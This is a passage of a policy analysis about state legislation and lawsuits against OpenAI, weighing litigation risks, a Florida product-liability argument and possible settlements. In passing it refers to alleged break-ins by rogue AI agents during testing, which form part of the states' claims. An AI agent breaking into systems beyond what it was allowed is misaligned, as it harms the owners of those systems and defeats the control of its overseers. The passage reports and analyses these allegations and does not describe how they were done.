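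Utah is the best example of political framing drawing attention away from catastrophic risk, because its chatbot bill went ahead while its frontier bill stalled. Once legislators can satisfy worried parents with a narrower law, parents have less reason to fight for the broader one. Supporters of frontier rules may have lost some allies this way because of the exemption for child safety, though the White House would probably have opposed Utah's frontier bill anyway.

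Rivalry with China has also had mixed effects. It may have increased both opposition in Washington to regulation and official interest in what the models can do.

### Can a combined case backfire?

A lawsuit that covers both children's safety and rogue AI agents could lose on one subject and damage the case on the other. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. Florida's attorney general included his warning about human extinction in a defective-design claim, which requires a product. If judges accept OpenAI's argument in the shooting suits, they could weaken that claim and make it harder to use product law after a future disaster.

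The danger is real but limited. A federal court's reading of Florida law does not bind the state's own judges, and in the Character.AI case another federal judge in Florida had already let claims go ahead on the basis that the app was a product. Florida's deception claims would survive in any case, because courts decide each claim separately and a state can lose on defective design but still win on false advertising.

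An overreaching request could do more harm. If a Florida judge refuses to halt OpenAI's new models because a consumer statute gives no standard for doing so, every developer will cite the decision. Lawyers may then struggle to get a narrower order from another judge, even after a worse incident. Talk of civilizational collapse in a case about a chatbot could also make a judge doubt the state's more careful claims.

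The allegations about children could also weaken before trial. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media has since found that some of the new protections do not work as intended. If OpenAI fixes those protections, the states' case will be less sympathetic and will have to rely more on the break-ins, which are harder to explain to a jury.

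A settlement is more likely than a collapse. Meta settled with nearly every state by paying money and adding protections for children, and OpenAI could offer something similar. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt the same measures, since a company under strict rules wants its rivals to follow them too. A settlement that covered AI agent testing could give OpenAI the same reason to support frontier rules for everyone.

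But the states might also drop the claim about agents in exchange for stronger parental controls, which are easier to announce. Companies usually insist that a settlement release them from all claims over the same conduct, so states that settled could lose the right to sue over the break-ins. They could exclude the break-ins from the release, but OpenAI would probably want to pay less to settle.
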